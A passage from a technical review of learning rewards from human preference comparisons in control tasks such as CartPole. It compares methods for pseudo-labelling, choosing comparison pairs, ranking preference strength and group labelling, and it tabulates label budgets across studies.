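They then repeated the Cartpole-swingup test with 12 people as labellers, and SDP again beat PEBBLE. SDP policies averaged 649 with labellers who had no computer science background and 614 with those who did. Both averages are higher than the 534 from the synthetic labeller, but they don't show that human labels were better, because the human runs used a larger policy network and fewer training steps. On Pendulum-swingup, with 40 labels from each of seven people, the results varied much more.

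SDP depends on the random behaviour being bad. When Muslimani and Taylor used data from a fully trained policy in Cheetah-run, the method failed. It can tolerate some good steps in the random data, though. In Quadruped-walk, some random steps had a true reward close to 1, and SDP still doubled the return.

In a swing-up task the pole starts hanging down, so a random policy rarely gets it upright. In ordinary CartPole the pole starts upright, and every step of a random episode earns the full reward of +1, but SDP would label all of those steps as worthless.

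Fixed-length episodes only partly solve this. If the pole falls at step 20 of 500 and stays down, about 96% of the pseudo-labels are right. But the wrong ones include every step where the pole is upright, so the comparison labels would first have to correct them. Using only the steps after the first 50 would avoid the problem, but the experimenter would have to know that the early steps are the good ones.

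### Starting from good behaviour

Demonstrations should help because they show the pole upright, which an untrained policy can't achieve. But two Delft students who combined demonstrations with comparisons got worse agents than they did from one source alone.

Part of the reason may be that both first learned a reward from the demonstrations. If the demonstrator lets the cart drift before correcting it, the learned reward may favour drifting. A few hundred comparison labels then have to correct a reward model that already fits thousands of demonstrated steps. If the labelled segments rarely show drifting, they can do little to correct it.

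An experimenter could instead cut the demonstrations into segments and add them to the pool for comparison. In the example where the pole falls at step 20 of 500, only about 8 in 100 random pairs of 10-step segments have a preferred segment. If every pair contains one demonstrated segment of steady balancing and one segment from the random policy, about 98 in 100 pairs have a preferred segment. An occasional mistake by the demonstrator would then affect a few pairs without shaping the whole reward.

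These pairs soon become repetitive because nearly all of them show that an upright pole is better than a fallen one. They would be most useful in the first round of labels, before the policy can balance long enough to produce its own good segments.

Hejna and Sadigh tested how much the quality of examples matters, using a different method, which learns from examples of success. They gave it 200 states of a simulated robot running at a target speed. With states from an expert policy, it learned more slowly than their pre-trained reward model did with 200 labels, and ended with a lower score. This comparison is uneven, since only the reward model had been pre-trained on other speeds. They then took states from random behaviour and changed only the recorded speed to the target. The method's performance collapsed, because the joint positions in those states didn't belong to a running robot.

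### Choosing which pair to ask about

Selection by ensemble disagreement depends only on how far apart the reward models' predictions are, whereas selection by expected information, as in the BALD rule that Clarke used, also depends on how close they are to certainty.

The two rules can rank pairs differently. Suppose two reward models give probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 that the labeller prefers the first segment of one pair, and 0.01 and 0.21 for another pair. The spread is 0.2 for both pairs, but the BALD formula gives an expected information of 0.02 for the first and 0.06 for the second. If the labeller chooses the first segment in the second pair, that answer is 21 times as likely under one model as under the other, so it nearly settles which model is right. Neither answer to the first pair distinguishes the models as strongly.

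Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, call ensemble disagreement a crude approximation of information gain. They replace the ensemble with a single network and a Laplace approximation, which measures how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from their best values. A steep rise means that few other weights fit the labels almost as well, so the labels constrain the weights tightly. They apply the approximation only to the network's last layer to keep the calculation manageable.

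Their selection rule draws one plausible reward from this approximation and finds the candidate that scores highest under it. It then picks a rival using a weighted mix of two scores, which measure how strong the rival is and how uncertain the outcome of the comparison would be. In 38 runs on a two-dimensional test function, weighting the two scores equally found the best point with the fewest comparisons.

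That test function is the Rosenbrock function, a curved valley often used to test optimisation methods. On it, Cercola and colleagues' method ended with 44% less error than an older preference-based method. But they compared their rule for choosing pairs with random choice only on a small language model, and they didn't test control tasks. Learning a reward for control is also harder than finding the best point of a function, because the reward has to rank bad states against each other. A rule that always includes the current favourite may collect few labels on bad behaviour.

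### Why early uncertainty estimates are poor

All the rules above need an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty, and that estimate is least accurate at the start, when choosing pairs well would save the most labels.

With ten labels, every network in an ensemble can usually fit the data perfectly. The networks disagree about unlabeled pairs mainly because they started from different random weights, so their disagreement carries little information about the task. The ensembles are also small, and if predictions from different networks follow a bell curve, the spread measured from three of them is typically off by about half. An experimenter who picks the most disputed of many pairs will therefore often pick one that looks disputed only by chance.

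A Laplace approximation has a different weakness. In the earlier example, 30 labels all agreed and a penalty of (k/2)w² kept the single weight w from growing forever. The approximate standard deviation of w is then

1 / √(k + 30p(1 − p)),

where p is the fitted probability of the labeller's choice. For k = 1 this is 0.56, for k = 0.1 it is 1.4, and for k = 0.01 it is 3.7. The labels are identical in all three cases, so the experimenter's choice of penalty largely decides how uncertain the model appears. Approximating only the last layer also treats the features from the earlier layers as certain, even though the network learned them from the same few labels.

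This fits Clarke's null result in CartPole and the similar result for PreferenceEKF. Hejna and Sadigh compared disagreement-based selection to random selection on Meta-World, with pre-trained reward models. Disagreement-based selection helped in some tasks, particularly opening a drawer, and made no difference in others.

They also found that people struggled with the selected pairs, which often looked identical. The rule depends on the labeller seeing whatever difference the networks disagree about. If the labeller can't see it, the answer is close to random. The researchers let people skip such pairs and, in Meta-World, chose half of all the pairs at random.

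### Choosing pairs that are easy to compare

An experimenter can also choose pairs without using the reward model. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses only the motion of the robot's hand. It draws random pairs of segments, keeps the 30% with the most motion, and from these chooses the pairs whose main directions of motion differ most. This method works equally well however many labels have been collected.

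The published formula for direction finds the line along which the hand mostly moves, but doesn't determine which of the line's two directions to use. Two identical movements could therefore count as opposite ones unless the code handles this separately.

The method averaged a 97% success rate on six Meta-World tasks, using 250 labels for four of them and 1,000 for the other two. The same learning algorithm without the additions averaged 54%. Some of that gain came from a second change, a bonus for visiting states that are common in the labelled segments but that the policy has rarely reached. Each change also improved results when used alone.

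All the training labels came from a synthetic labeller, which labels similar segments as reliably as different ones, so the gain can't have come from making the comparisons easier to judge, which was one of the aims. More motion may have given the reward model more varied states to learn from. The benefit could be larger with human labellers, since clear pairs should also reduce mistakes. When Ni and colleagues made 10% of the labels wrong, the success rate fell sharply.

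The motion rule would be a bad fit for CartPole. It would rightly skip pairs of fallen poles lying still, but it would also skip steady balancing, which involves hardly any movement.

### Asking how strong a preference is

A plain comparison label doesn't distinguish between a slight preference and an overwhelming one. ResponseRank, a method by Kaufmann and colleagues, adds information about preference strength by ranking the comparisons from strongest to weakest. The ranking can come from response times, since people tend to answer faster when the choice is obvious. Because some people are faster than others, the method ranks each person's answers separately.

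The reward model then has to reproduce the ranking. For each comparison, let s be the return of the preferred segment minus the return of the other, as the reward model predicts them. Suppose there are two comparisons with s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 0.5. The method adds a third item fixed at 0, which marks the point where a preference would reverse. The probability that the first comparison ranks highest, the second next and the fixed item last is

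e² / (e² + e^0.5 + 1) × e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1) = 0.46.

If the labeller's first preference was the weaker one, the probability of the recorded order is only 0.14, so training would lower s₁ and raise s₂. When the ranking contains a single comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

In CartPole, ranking comparisons by strength of preference could show that the gap between an upright pole and a fallen one is larger than the gap between an upright pole and a leaning one. Error-free choices don't show this directly. Ranking 16 comparisons can provide up to 44 extra bits, or 2.8 per comparison, beyond the one bit from each choice.

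In simulated choice data, Kaufmann and colleagues matched the accuracy of the Bradley–Terry model with 61% to 83% of the labels. Their control experiments used three simulated robots and a driving task, with 5,000 comparisons each, 4,000 of them for training. The preference strengths came from the true returns, so they were better than a person could provide. Policies generally improved, but the differences were often within the confidence intervals. With 4,000 training labels, ordinary choices may already have supplied most of the information needed to train the reward model.

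Knowing how strong each preference is doesn't help if all the preferences are equally strong. Under CartPole's failure reward, two segments either tie or differ by exactly 1, so a synthetic labeller has no differences in strength to rank. People's response times can also be a poor guide to strength, as they were when people compared pieces of text while answering other questions.

### Judging groups and lists

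*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that shows a person all the recorded behaviours in clusters. The person picks two groups, moves any misplaced clips, and says which group is better. The program turns this one judgement into several comparison labels. For two groups of eight clips, it makes eight pairs and includes every clip in at least one. Making all 64 possible pairs often left the policy stuck on mediocre behaviour.

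They tested three kinds of simulated user on six tasks, with a budget of 400 comparisons and five runs each. The first compared pairs chosen by disagreement, and the second compared groups chosen in a similar way. The third chose its own groups, spreading its comparisons from the worst behaviours to the best. The table shows the final returns for four of the tasks.

| Task | Pairs | Groups chosen by disagreement | Groups chosen by the user |
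|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 18,059 | 18,363 | 18,259 |
| GridWorld | 762 | 712 | 770 |
| Hopper | 1,221 | 1,754 | 2,053 |
| Walker | 92 | 118 | 603 |

MountainCar, in which a car has to reach a finish line, is the closest of these tasks to CartPole, and the three methods differed by less than 2% on it. The gains from comparing groups were larger on the walking and hopping robots. But comparing groups also produced more labels, an average of 690 when the user chose the groups and 1,209 when they were chosen by disagreement, against 400 for pairs.

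When Kompatscher and colleagues gave all three methods the same number of labels, groups chosen by disagreement did significantly worse than ordinary pairs. This makes sense because when a program picks both groups, the person makes only one choice between them, however many labels the program makes from it. A person who sorts 16 clips into a better eight and a worse eight provides much more information, up to 13.7 bits. The simulated user who chose the groups averaged more than the one who compared pairs, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.078). The user choosing groups also knew the true returns, which a person wouldn't.

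In a small evaluation with expert users, the group interface yielded 86.7% more labels than pairwise comparison. It also reduced errors, probably because one misjudged clip matters less in a group. The extra labels partly repeat each other, so the gain in information was probably smaller than 86.7%.

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* asks its image-and-text model for a listwise label, which ranks several behaviours. Ranking five segments gives up to 6.9 bits of information and the order of all ten pairs among them, while the labeller looks at five segments instead of the twenty in ten separate pairs. But the ten pairs aren't independent, because if A beats B and B beats C, the label for A and C adds nothing. Long lists are also harder to order, and one misplaced segment can make several pairs wrong.

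### How many labels larger tasks use

The number of labels used in larger control tasks ranges from under a hundred to a hundred thousand. The last column shows how long a person would need to provide them at 4 seconds per comparison, about the average that Christiano and colleagues measured.

| Experiment | Tasks | Labels per task | Time at 4 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslimani and Taylor | Cartpole-swingup | 48 | 3 minutes |
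| Hejna and Sadigh | Meta-World, after pre-training | 200 to 2,500 | 13 minutes to 3 hours |
| Ni and colleagues | Meta-World | 250 or 1,000 | 17 or 67 minutes |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Simulated robots and driving | 5,000 | 6 hours |
| *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* | MuJoCo robots | 100,000 | 111 hours |

The two largest budgets are practical only with a synthetic labeller. They also don't show how many labels the tasks need, since researchers testing a new loss or algorithm have good reason to use plenty of labels.

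Results for the same method can vary a lot between papers. On Meta-World's door-locking task, after 500,000 training steps, PEBBLE succeeded 60% of the time with 250 labels in tests by Ni and colleagues, but only 38% with 500 labels in tests by Muslimani and Taylor. When a method beats PEBBLE in one paper, part of its lead could therefore come from how well the researchers set up PEBBLE.

Labelling also takes longer than 4 seconds per comparison if the person has to wait for the policy to train. Each person in the Cartpole-swingup study gave 96 labels, 48 for each method, in a session of 1 to 1.5 hours, or roughly 40 to 55 seconds per label including instructions and practice. Hejna and Sadigh had one person train four policies at once on a reaching task and collected 192 labels in about 28 minutes, or 9 seconds per label. For a small experiment, running several policies in parallel may save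 more of the person's time than choosing pairs more cleverly.

### When a learned reward is worth having

A learned reward is most useful when the goal is hard to write down. Kompatscher and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a double backflip with 1,032 labels in 34 minutes, and a two-legged one to do the splits with 616 labels in 40 minutes. Neither behaviour has a standard reward, and writing one would mean describing how every joint should move over time.

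The cart-pole tasks are much easier to describe. For Cartpole-swingup, Muslimani and Taylor told their labellers to prefer the clip where the pole swings higher, and to treat rapid spinning as worse than barely moving. Anyone who can write those instructions could write a reward based on the pole's height and speed in a few lines of code. That would be faster than learning the reward from labels, though learning it is still a good way to test the method.

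People also need to be able to judge the behaviour by eye. They can easily see whether a pole is upright, but it is much harder to tell from a short clip whether a robot is running at 1.5 or 1.75 metres per second, even though a formula can score the speed exactly. In the four-person test of the pre-trained reward model on a reaching task, performance began to decline once a person's labels agreed with the true reward less than 75% of the time.

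Finally, the labels have to add information that isn't already available from the task. In CartPole, the early end of an episode can reveal the goal. An experimenter can check for this before collecting labels by running the random-reward baseline, which needs none. If agents trained this way already balance the pole, comparison labels aren't needed for that goal, though they could still be useful for teaching a preference that the ending doesn't reveal, such as keeping the cart near the middle of the track.
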